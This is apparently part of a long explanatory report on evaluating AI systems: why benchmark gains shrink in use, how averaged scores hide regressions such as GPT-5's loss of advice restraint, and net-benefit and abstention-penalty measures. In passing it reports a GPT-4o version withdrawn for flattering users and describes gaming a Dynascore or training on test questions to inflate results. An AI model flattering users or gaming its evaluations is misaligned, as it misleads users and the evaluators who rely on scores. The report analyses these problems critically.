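Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 faulty drafts, or 90%. Applying that average to the high-scoring system would suggest that review leaves 0.5 faulty drafts per 100, but it leaves 5. The system with the higher benchmark score therefore gives the worse final result. In Reynolds's notation, let B be the benchmark score, D the fault in the draft and Z the final result. Predicting Z from B requires P(Z | D, B), but a study of review that ignores which system wrote the draft supplies only P(Z | D).

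Reynolds accepts that existing theories of testing have room for his principle, which could be seen as merely restating the rule that evidence must fit the claim. It is useful in practice because different organisations usually produce the evidence about a model and the evidence about the workplace, and nobody may be responsible for checking that the two fit together. He cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because the tools drew on trusted databases. A later evaluation found invented content in more than 17% of queries for two of the products.

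Studies can support the same conclusion even if they don't form a chain. METR's reviews and the GitHub records use quite different methods, and both suggest that some of the gain is lost after a model has written the code. A company can also skip the benchmark and measure its own releases before and after it adopts a tool. It would learn more about its own case this way than from any combination of published percentages, but it wouldn't learn whether the tool would help another company.

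### Why the losses may shrink

Agents can revise their work after feedback, but METR's reviewers could not request revisions. A model that ignores a project's naming rules will often fix this after one comment, so the acceptance rate after two or three rounds might be much higher. Better instructions could prevent some of the faults. But every round takes a maintainer's time, which is the scarce input in Demirer and colleagues' account. METR suggests measuring how long it takes to finish a change with and without an agent, which would count both the extra acceptances and the extra reviewing.

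Bottlenecks can also loosen. In the equal-weight example, unlimited help with coding raises output by 26%. If the human stage also becomes 50% more productive, ten times as much AI-assisted input raises output by 89%. There are signs of such a change. Autonomous agents, which open pull requests themselves, raised the number of pull requests by 72%, much more than the formula implies for a tool that only writes code. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Demirer recommends smaller teams, more staff for the final stages and using AI to shorten approvals. The proposals are sensible, but his study doesn't test them.

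The gains in releases also varied by tool. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's interactive agent, but the estimates were close to zero for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. The tools may differ, or more skilled programmers may have chosen Claude Code. If the tools caused the difference, the average gain across tools understates what good ones can already do.

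Some benefits may arrive late. Widely used agents date from February 2025, and the data on app stores end in May 2026. A new app needs time to find users, and its makers need several versions to learn what those users want. The GitHub data partly fit this pattern, because the effect on releases built up gradually instead of appearing at adoption. The study also misses some benefits, because it doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use and has no direct measure of quality. For example, it would not include a bank that repaired its payment system faster.

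Problems can also appear late or stay hidden. Code that no one has reviewed carefully may work for a year and then be hard to change, and the 30-week window in the GitHub study is too short to show this. So missing data aren't evidence for either side. If use of new apps were still flat after another two or three years, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting loss than the first few months of data.

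## Why can an average score rise while something important gets worse?

Developers who test many functions usually combine the results into one *aggregate score*. Most aggregate scores allow *compensation*, which means that a gain on one component can cancel a loss on another. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on coding, on factual accuracy and on responding to medical emergencies. After an update it scores 90, 70 and 35. Whether it has improved on average depends on the kind of average:

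| Rule | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by 3 | 60 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the cube root | 60 | 60.4 |
| Harmonic mean | Divide 3 by the sum of 1/score | 60 | 55.6 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 60 | 35 |

The three tests are accurate in this example. The loss on medical emergencies drops out of sight only when the developer combines them.

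### What each rule assumes about value

Each rule suits some situation:

- The arithmetic mean suits a company with three equally large groups of customers who each use one function. If the scores are percentages of requests handled well, the share of well-handled requests rises from 60% to 65%.
- The geometric mean suits a task with three steps that must all succeed. If the steps fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the three rates, which rises from 21.6% to about 22.1%.
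- The harmonic mean suits speeds. If the scores are tasks per hour and a worker needs equal numbers of each task, the overall pace falls from 60 an hour to 55.6.
- The minimum suits a production line, which runs only as fast as its slowest stage.

All four belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + ... + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0 and the minimum as p falls without limit. Choosing p sets an *exchange rate*, the amount of one outcome worth giving up for one unit of another. A point gained on a component at level a is worth about (b/a)^(1−p) points on a component at level b. After the update, a point on medical emergencies (35) is worth 1 point on coding (90) under the arithmetic mean, 2.6 under the geometric mean and 6.6 under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum,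 no number of coding points makes up for a point lost on medical emergencies. The update counts as an improvement for any p above about −0.09.

A product is stricter than a sum, but a gain in one part can still make up for a loss in another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, use a product to build a scale for judging emotional support. A language model proposes changes to the scale, and the researchers keep a change only if it raises the product of four properties, each between 0 and 1, such as the scale's reliability and its ability to tell models apart. If one property rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while another falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the product of the two rises from 0.40 to 0.45. One property can therefore grow at another's expense, although the researchers write that this can't happen. Because no property can exceed 1, a large enough fall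 can't be made up for. If the second property had fallen to 0.3, the product of the two could not have been higher than 0.30, which is below the original 0.40.

### A stricter average for general ability

The choice of averaging rule can change how close a model appears to be to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range and level of a well-educated adult's abilities. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 on ten abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and took the arithmetic mean. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that a model could score well this way while lacking an essential ability. Fourati instead calculates the generalized mean M_p for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

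| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's average over p | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI on the arithmetic mean, but about a quarter of the way on Fourati's stricter measure. Relative progress is faster on the stricter measure, where GPT-5 scores 3.4 times as high as GPT-4, compared with 2.1 times as high on the arithmetic mean.

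Much of the collapse comes from GPT-5's score of 0 for storing long-term memories, because a single zero makes a geometric or harmonic mean zero whatever the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of 0.000001, but the result then depends on the floor. With a floor 10,000 times higher, which is still no more than one point out of 100, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 40 instead of 16. Fourati also imagines a model that matches GPT-5 except for a memory score of 30. That change adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

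One argument for the new measure is that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so a severe weakness in one can limit what a person or machine does with the other. Fourati also supports the measure by pointing out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weaker evidence, because with two models and two unrelated scales, the match could easily be coincidence.

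How far that argument applies depends on the use. An assistant that remembers nothing from last week can still fix a programmer's bug, so a measure that falls to nearly zero for lack of memory understates the assistant's value to her. The same gap may prevent the assistant from helping someone manage a long illness. A stricter average corrects one kind of error in an arithmetic mean, but neither average estimates the assistant's net value for both people.

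### Overshoot raises the average

None of these rules can show that a function has gone past its best level. Suppose the third component is warmth, w, and it contributes

100 − (w − 60)²/16

to the value of a conversation. If a developer raises warmth from 60 to 80, the contribution falls from 100 to 75. With the other two components at 60, the arithmetic mean gains 6.7 points. The geometric mean rises to 66.0 and the harmonic mean to 65.5, while the minimum stays at 60.

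The same is true of any rule that rewards an increase in any component, whatever the weights. Giving warmth a negative weight wouldn't help either, because it would penalise the useful increase from 20 to 60 as well as the harmful one from 60 to 80.

The developer has to convert warmth's level into its contribution to value before averaging. The average then falls from (60 + 60 + 100)/3 = 73.3 to 65. A simpler method gives full marks within a target range and fewer outside it. In this example, a range of 50 to 70 would work well because warmth's contribution there is never below 93.

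Some test designers already score models by how close they come to a target. On one of Huang and colleagues' scales, a model loses marks for excessive sympathy or clinical distance, and does best when its tone matches the user's. Designers must judge the right level, which may differ between users. If they choose the wrong target, an elaborate scoring formula could be worse than an ordinary average.

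### Units and weights

Averages also treat a point on one test as equal to a point on another. Reynolds objects that rescaling every measure to run from 0 to 1 changes the range of the numbers but not what a difference means. A rise of 0.10 in benchmark accuracy is not equivalent to a fall of 0.10 in the probability that a legal draft contains a mistake, or in a client's losses.

Even the choice of scale can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X scores 84 and 50 on two tests, and model Y scores 80 and 60. Y has the higher average, 70 to 67. But if all current models score between 75 and 85 on the first test, an evaluator might rescale that range to 0–100. X then has 90 and 50, Y has 50 and 60, and X leads by 70 to 55, though neither model has changed. The evaluator could also reverse the ranking with the original scores by giving the first test more than about 71% of the weight.

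Sometimes it isn't clear which end of a scale is good. One of Huang and colleagues' nine dimensions rates how severely a model contradicts itself, and the instructions could be read to mean that a 10 was either a lot of contradiction or none. Their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 222 conversations at least 8 out of 10 on this dimension. A second judge, GPT-5.4, scored 218 of those below 3. Dropping the dimension hardly changed the ranking of the leading models, so an average can hide such a fault.

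The problem of weights is larger when a test covers many areas of life. The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* combines 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, on subjects such as privacy, mental health, learning and personal finance. A model passes a *positive metric* if it shows the beneficial behaviour described, and a *negative metric* if it avoids the harmful behaviour described. For each metric, a language model plays a teenager or an adult in six conversations of up to six turns, and another language model judges the transcripts.

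Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the pass rate was 68.7% on positive metrics and 53.1% on negative ones. Together they give 62%, a figure that treats one useful behaviour as equal to one avoided harm. It also covers very different results:

| Area | Beneficial behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
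| Career and finance | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The models are better at physical health than at career and finance only if beneficial behaviour carries more than about 78% of the weight. The gap between the two physical-health rates also suggests that the models went too far. They usually gave useful information, but they often also diagnosed an illness or recommended medication without a clinician's oversight. A test of helpfulness alone might well reward them for that.

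The main analysis in ImpactBench counts every conversation equally, so a benchmark with more metrics has more influence. A second analysis counts every benchmark equally. Suppose one benchmark has 100 metrics and another has 10. Model A passes 70% of the first and 40% of the second, and model B passes 65% and 60%. Model A leads by 67.3% to 64.5% when conversations count equally, and model B leads by 62.5% to 55% when benchmarks do. Neither scheme measures importance, because the number of metrics partly reflects how finely someone divided a subject, and the number of benchmarks reflects how many groups have written about it. Weights can also come from what users say or show they prefer, though someone has to measure those preferences.

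With so many metrics, a serious failure can have almost no effect on the overall pass rate. If a model went from always passing to always failing on one metric about responding to a mental-health crisis, that rate would fall by 0.12 percentage points. Six more passes on other metrics would offset the drop.

The researchers told the simulated user to try to make the model fail, so these pass rates don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. They also don't show what happens to a person afterwards. The automated judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was itself one of the ten models tested, although a majority of outside experts agreed with its verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

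### GPT-5 and unwanted advice

A loss of this kind seems to have occurred between two real models. Huang and colleagues studied how models support people who are lonely, grieving or distressed. One of their nine dimensions, advice restraint, measures whether a model holds back from offering solutions when the user only wants to be heard. They scored it from 1 to 10 over three-turn conversations in which GPT-5.5 played the user.

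On 26 scenarios that both models completed, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on restraint than its predecessor, GPT-4.1 (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. Among 26 comparisons between neighbouring versions of models from several companies, the next-largest fall in restraint was 0.47. If restraint was worth protecting, anyone who chose a model by its average score would have missed this regression.

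Huang and colleagues attribute the small change in the average partly to gains elsewhere, including 0.56 points for recalling what the user had said. But a fall of 2.44 points on one of nine dimensions lowers the average by only 0.27 if nothing else changes. If both figures come from the same conversations, the other eight dimensions must together have fallen by 0.44 points. So the loss was hard to see mainly because the average spread it over nine dimensions. In the paper's comparison of leading models, GPT-5 even has a higher overall average than GPT-4.1 (about 8.3 against 8.04).

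GPT-5 could still show restraint. When the researchers told it to reflect the user's feelings and not to advise unless asked, its restraint score rose from 5.91 to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual 8.27. A company that had noticed the problem might have fixed much of it with one instruction. The later GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points without that instruction. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI pushed GPT-5 too far toward helpfulness in training, but they acknowledge that outsiders can't test this.

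The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave GPT-5's ordinary replies 5.91, while two judges from other companies gave them between 8.1 and 8.5. On those judges' scales, the fall from GPT-4.1 may be considerably smaller. A simple count of phrases such as "you should" or "have you tried" supports the direction without relying on any judge, with unsolicited advice in about 35% of GPT-5's replies and 18% of GPT-4.1's.

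It is also unclear how much the change mattered to users. Huang and colleagues did not have people rate conversations on the same scale, and the scores from their panel of language models agreed only moderately with ratings by people who had received emotional support in an earlier set of real conversations. They argue that people disagree too much about such conversations to serve as a standard. That is a reason to treat human ratings with care, but it doesn't show that the panel's scores measure what helps. The published scale also describes giving too much advice but not too little, so it could reward a model that keeps listening to someone who badly needs a practical suggestion.

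A model could show more restraint without giving worse support in other respects. In the comparison of leading models, GLM-5, a Chinese model with public weights, had the highest restraint score and the highest overall average, both 9.58. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.17 on restraint, higher than on any of the five other dimensions that Huang and colleagues list individually, which contradicts their claim that restraint is the weakest dimension of every leading model.

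### A false alarm

Looking at each component separately can also mislead, because noise can look like a loss. An earlier draft of the paper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had lost 0.63 points of restraint compared with Opus 4.6, but that result came from only four scenarios that both models had completed. When Huang and colleagues ran both models on the same 30 scenarios, they found a gain of 0.30 in restraint and improvements on all nine dimensions. Even that gain in restraint is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.13 to +0.75.

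False alarms become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. Nine dimensions and 26 pairs of versions give 234 possible changes. If none were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would still make about 12 look significant. Huang and colleagues therefore used a test that accounts for all 234 comparisons, and chance alone would produce a fall as large as GPT-5's less than 0.5% of the time. A developer who checks many components needs either a similar correction or a second set of conversations to confirm any changes found in the first.

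### Changes that cancel within one test

Compensation can happen inside a single score as well, because a test score is itself an average over questions. Reynolds describes how an evaluator can measure what the average leaves out. Suppose each of N questions gets a score from 0 to 1 under ordinary conditions and again under altered ones, for example with irrelevant text added. Let δᵢ be the change on question i. The net change and the *instability* are

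L = (δ₁ + ... + δ_N)/N

I = (|δ₁| + ... + |δ_N|)/N

A third measure, *worst-tail degradation*, is the average loss among the questions that got worse the most, such as the worst 10%. Reynolds compares three invented sets of 100 questions:

| Set | L | I | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no question changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 50 questions gain 0.20 and 50 lose 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
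| C: no question changes, but ten do very badly both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The net change is zero for all three sets. Set B differs from set A in its instability, but no measure of change distinguishes set C from set A. The ten bad questions in set C have an expected loss of 0.80 both before and after the alteration, so an evaluator can find such failures only by measuring how bad they are.

Reynolds checked whether estimates from noisy data can tell these situations apart. He simulated a case like set C so that he knew the true values. He estimated the worst-tail change at 0.0013, when the true value was 0, and the expected loss on the worst tenth of the questions at 0.7911, when the true value was 0.80. Two accurate summaries of the same data can therefore give opposite impressions, where one shows almost no deterioration and the other shows very serious failures. Reynolds doesn't claim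 that such cases are common, since he built this one to contain the difference.

There is real evidence for something like set B. Reynolds cites data released in 2026 by Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant context to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons between models and benchmarks, the median size of the net change was 0.0068, while the median instability was 0.0678. Scores on individual questions moved about ten times as much as the average did. The comparisons share questions and involve related models, so they don't show how often this happens elsewhere. Some of the movement may also be ordinary variation between attempts.

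The simulation also shows how to avoid a false alarm about the worst cases. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the alteration makes no difference. With one attempt under each condition, the model will answer about 25 questions correctly without the alteration and wrongly with it. An evaluator who picks the ten worst changes will then see accuracy on those ten fall from 100% to 0%. Reynolds avoids this by splitting the attempts, using one half to choose the questions and the other half to measure the change. In this example, the second half would show no change on average.

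### The case for a single index

The best reason to use an average is that it reduces noise. Suppose each of nine scores has a standard error of 0.6, and an update truly improves every one by 0.4. No single score shows a clear improvement. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is 0.6/√9 = 0.2, so the improvement is twice the standard error and easier to detect. The benefit shrinks when the errors are correlated, as they may be when one judge produces every score. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is about 0.45.

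An average also loses less information when the scores rise and fall together, as scores for different functions often do. In Huang and colleagues' data, one underlying factor accounts for 71% of the variation between models across the nine dimensions, and two of the dimensions correlate at 0.90. Dropping two of the nine leaves the ranking of the models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

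However, a model can still get worse at one thing even when scores are highly correlated. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.9 across many models, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Predicting the second score from the first will still typically be off by about 4.4 points. That error hardly matters when comparing a very weak model with a very strong one. But if two neighbouring versions differ by 3 points on the first score, the second could easily have moved the other way. GPT-5's loss of restraint appeared in the same data in which most dimensions rose and fell together.

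Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, relies on such correlations in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare pupils who have taken different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score, as a fraction, is

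1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the expected scores as close as possible to the published ones. With a slope of 1, for example, a model with a capability of 3 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2, but only 27% on one with a difficulty of 4. Epoch can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as enough other results connect those tests. It can also add harder benchmarks when leading models reach the top of the old ones, which isn't possible with an average over a fixed set of tests.

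The index still contains weights, although nobody sets them individually. If most of the available benchmarks test mathematics and programming, the index will mostly measure ability in those subjects. Its zero point and unit are conventions, so saying that one model is 10% more capable than another is meaningless. The formula also treats a higher score on any benchmark as greater capability. If Epoch included a test of warmth, the index would count an excessively warm model as more capable.

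A large loss on one benchmark barely lowers a model's estimated capability if the model scores as expected on dozens of others. For example, the model with a capability of 3 might score 40% on a benchmark where its expected score is 73%. The 33-point shortfall is still visible as a *residual*, the difference between the actual and expected scores, so readers learn more if they can see the residuals next to the index.

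For some questions, a single index is a better guide than any one test. It can show whether leading models are improving faster than they were two years ago, or roughly how well a new model should do on an ordinary benchmark it hasn't taken. But it can't show whether a new version handles emergencies worse than the old one, so a hospital needs a separate test of emergencies with enough cases to detect a loss. A company deciding whether switching is worth the cost needs to know what each function is worth to the people who use it, which the index doesn't measure either.

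## Can the net value of an AI system be measured?

Evaluators can estimate the net value of an AI system, but someone always has to decide how much each outcome counts relative to the others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that gains in privacy can reduce fairness, that gains in safety can reduce accuracy, and that there is no framework for navigating such trade-offs. Medical researchers have had a framework since 2006 for a simpler problem, in which a model predicts who has or will develop a disease and a doctor decides whom to treat.

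### Net benefit in medicine

A model that flags patients for treatment produces true positives (ill patients it flags) and false positives (healthy patients it flags). To compare the two, a doctor or patient first names the risk p at which treating and not treating seem equally good. At that risk, the chance of illness times the benefit of treatment must equal the chance of health times the harm of needless treatment. The harm of a false positive is therefore p/(1 − p) times the benefit of a true positive. Someone who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine needless treatments to treat one patient who is ill. For n patients, the *net benefit* is

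TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain that a rise of 0.01 is worth one more true positive per 100 people with no extra false positives. A low p suits statins, which do little harm to people who don't need them. A high p suits major surgery.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Model A flags 80 of them and 180 healthy patients. Model B flags 85 of them and 270 healthy patients. At p = 10%, A has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.060, and B has 0.085 − 0.270/9 = 0.055. Multiplying by 1,000 makes the figures easier to read:

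| Risk at which one would act | Model A | Model B | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 76.3 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 0 |
| 5% | 70.5 | 70.8 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 35.0 | 17.5 | −125.0 | 0 |

Model B finds 5 more ill patients and flags 90 more healthy ones, so it is better if a true positive is worth more than 18 false positives. The models tie at p = 1/19, or about 5.3%. (If the models reported a risk for each patient instead of a simple flag, the numbers of true and false positives would also change with p.)

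A *decision curve* plots net benefit against p. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives two rules for reading one. A model beats treating no one if the share of flagged patients who are ill is above p. In the example, this share is 31% for A and 24% for B. A model beats treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who are ill is below p. This share is 2.7% for A and 2.3% for B. So the best choice is to treat everyone when p is below 2.3%, use B when p is between 2.3% and 5.3%, use A when p is between 5.3% and 31%, and treat no one when p is higher.

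Researchers often compare medical models by their AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, counting ties as half. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.775. Choosing by AUC would give every user model A, although those with a p of 4% would do better with B, because the formula for AUC doesn't include p. Calibration isn't enough to choose between models either. In a calibrated model, for example, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% turn out to be ill. A model that gave every patient in the example a risk of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide whom to treat.

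Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if p doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of the treatment. Models with equal net benefit can also make different mistakes. At p = 10%, a third model with 85 true positives and 225 false positives would tie with A. Net benefit is also subject to chance. With 1,000 patients, the difference between A and B has a standard error of at least 2.5 at p = 10% and 2.3 at p = 5%. A's lead of 5 at 10% is therefore only moderately good evidence that A is better there, and B's lead of 0.3 at 5% is no evidence that B is better.

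Researchers now debate whether developers should also train models to maximise net benefit. Vickers and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this might produce more useful models, and called for research on when it does, according to Chi and Birbil (2026) in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*. Chi and Birbil built a system that gives people risk points for characteristics such as age or past debts, and chooses the points to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at several values of p. They tested it on eight public datasets and a large set of credit records, and report that it performed as well as or better than standard methods. However, Millard and colleagues show that net benefits at different values of p can't be added except under specific assumptions. If the weights in the sum are wrong, the model may be trained to maximise something nobody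 wants.

### When people disagree about value

One objection to any single measure of net value is that people want different things. Averaging their net benefits doesn't solve this. Suppose half the patients would accept treatment at a risk of 10% and half at 2.5%, and the models are equally accurate for both groups. The table shows A's lead over B per 1,000 patients under two assumptions:

| Assumption | Patients who act at 10% | Patients who act at 2.5% | Average |
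|---|---|---|---|
| A true positive is worth 1 to everyone | 5.0 | −2.7 | 1.2 |
| A false positive costs everyone 1 | 45 | −105 | −30 |

A scores higher under the first assumption, which the standard formula makes, but B scores much higher under the second. Both assumptions fit the patients' stated thresholds, because a threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. A patient may accept treatment at a low risk because it would help her a great deal or because it would hardly harm her.

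In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with two equally large groups. A diagnosis makes almost no difference to people in the first group, who act once their risk reaches 10%, but is a matter of life and death for those in the second, who act at 11%. An average that counts the groups equally gives far too much weight to the first. The paper proposes weighting each threshold by how much is at stake. For a group that gains b from a true positive and loses h from a false positive, this amounts to adding up b × TP − h × FP. The same applies when one model guides several treatments. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much.

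The remedy requires estimates of b and h, which are harder to obtain than a threshold. Often these estimates are unnecessary, because the same system can be the right choice for everyone even when people disagree about the threshold. If a panel of patients and doctors names thresholds between 8% and 15%, all of them should prefer A to B. If their thresholds run from 3% to 10%, some should prefer B and others A, and no calculation can make them agree. But an evaluator can still report that the choice depends on whether p is above 5.3%, and a hospital could use B for patients with low thresholds and A for the rest.

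### Wrong answers and declined questions

The same calculation applies to a language model that can either answer a question or decline to, with wrong answers in place of false positives. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many right answers and as few wrong ones as possible. That description doesn't include a rule for choosing between the two aims when they conflict.

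An exchange rate does. In the SimpleQA comparison in OpenAI's article *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, o4-mini had slightly more right answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini but far more wrong ones. These are their scores per 100 questions at different penalties, with the confidence needed to answer under the k/(k + 1) rule:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
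|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

The older model ranks higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04, so a user who preferred it would have to accept about 25 extra wrong answers for each extra right one. The choice between these two models is therefore easy even for people who disagree strongly about how bad errors are.

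But the better of two models may still not be worth using. A program that declined every question would score 0, and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores less than that once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.85 (22/26, its right answers divided by its wrong ones). However, the table applies different penalties to the same answers, and a model that knew the penalty might decline more often.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the penalty for a mistake in each question. For example, the instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and would give the corresponding penalty. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its formula, 0.75/(1 − 0.75), gives 3, the figure used in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).) An ideal penalty would match the harm that errors do in practice, but the paper considers this impractical because the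 harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Even if the stated penalty is arbitrary, one model could come first at every threshold by becoming more cautious as the penalty rises, whereas no model that makes mistakes can suit everyone if the penalty is hidden. Stating the penalty therefore partly answers the objection that people disagree, because a single model could serve both a pharmacist and a quiz player if each told it how cautious to be.

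A model can do this only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar rule to train and score models, and points out that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its estimates are accurate. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time. With a penalty of 3, it will answer and lose 0.6 points per question on average. A single penalty also treats all mistakes alike, although a wrong drug dose does more damage than a wrong film title.

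Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the firm's knowledge test, subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% right answers. From the published accuracy, net scores and error rates, one can work out how a heavier penalty would change the result:

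| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | about 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 2 |

Fable 5.1 is better if a wrong answer harms the user less than about half as much as a right one helps, which may be true for someone who can check each answer quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, claims that the net score matches a model's expected usefulness in real use. That can be right only for people whom a wrong answer harms about as much as a right one helps.

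The test does show considerable progress. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0, which is what a program would score by declining every question. The rise to 54 isn't due to an easier test, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

### Exchange rates inferred from choices

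An evaluator can try to find out what users would give up for a better model instead of setting a penalty. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue that public rankings serve users badly because only a model's rank counts. Suppose the models on a leaderboard score 78%, 81% and 92%, and the best one is very large. A small model that scores 85% might be ideal for a phone, but its developer would get little credit for it. Rankings by accuracy also ignore speed, energy use and memory, so the top model can be worthless to a user if it is too expensive for her to run.

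Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to publish the resources each model uses, so that users can set their own weights and filter out models that miss a minimum standard. An evaluator could estimate the weights for a group with similar needs by asking its members what they would pay for each improvement. If programmers would pay $2 more per 1,000 requests to halve the waiting time and $1 more for an extra point of accuracy, halving the wait is worth 2 points of accuracy to them.

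The evaluator could also infer the weights from the models people choose. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that companies rarely publish usage data, and that people often choose without full information. People may also choose what pleases them over what helps. Trial users seemed to like the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew because it flattered users, so weights based on their choices would have favoured it.

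*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced a leaderboard with adjustable weights for performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. A model scores well on fairness if its predictions stay the same when the researchers change names or gendered words in a text, and on robustness if they stay the same when the researchers add spelling mistakes or rephrase the text.

To combine these measures into one *Dynascore*, Ma and colleagues estimate an exchange rate between each measure and performance, which economists call the *marginal rate of substitution*. Suppose three models have these results:

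| Model | Performance | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 10 GB |
| Y | 78 | 11 GB |
| Z | 74 | 13 GB |

X scores 2 points higher than Y and uses 1 GB more, and Y scores 4 points higher than Z and uses 2 GB more. The average rate is 0.5 GB per point, so each gigabyte saved is worth 2 points. The leaderboard converts every measure into points of performance this way and takes a weighted average. By default, performance gets half the weight and the other measures share the rest equally.

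The method needs no survey, but its exchange rates depend on which models developers have built. They reflect users' preferences only if developers have already matched their models to those preferences. Ma and colleagues also count the difference between one model and the next as a trade-off even when one is better on both measures. The rates can also change abruptly while users' preferences stay the same. Suppose the example also included a model with a performance of 80.1 and 5 GB saved. Its difference from X is 50 GB per point, which raises the average rate to 17 GB per point. A gigabyte is then worth about 0.06 points instead of 2.

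Ma and colleagues acknowledge some of this sensitivity and describe the rates as a starting point for users to adjust, which is a fair use of them. For example, a company that runs software on small devices can give memory more weight and see which models then rank higher.

One of their results also shows how a developer could game a net measure. They tested a program that ignores the text and always predicts the most common answer. In sentiment analysis, it scored 35.9 for performance, compared with 53.3 for a simple language model called FastText, but its Dynascore was higher, at 57.9 against 57.4. The program scored 100 on both fairness and robustness because changing a name or adding a spelling mistake can't affect a prediction that never changes. It still ranked far below the good models, but a developer could exploit the same weakness by making a model less sensitive to what users write.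 Ma and colleagues gave performance half the weight partly to keep such programs from doing well. Requiring a minimum level of performance would exclude them.

Developers can also inflate a score by training a model on the test questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its knowledge questions private to check for this. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little sign of this kind of training so far.

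### Outcomes in use

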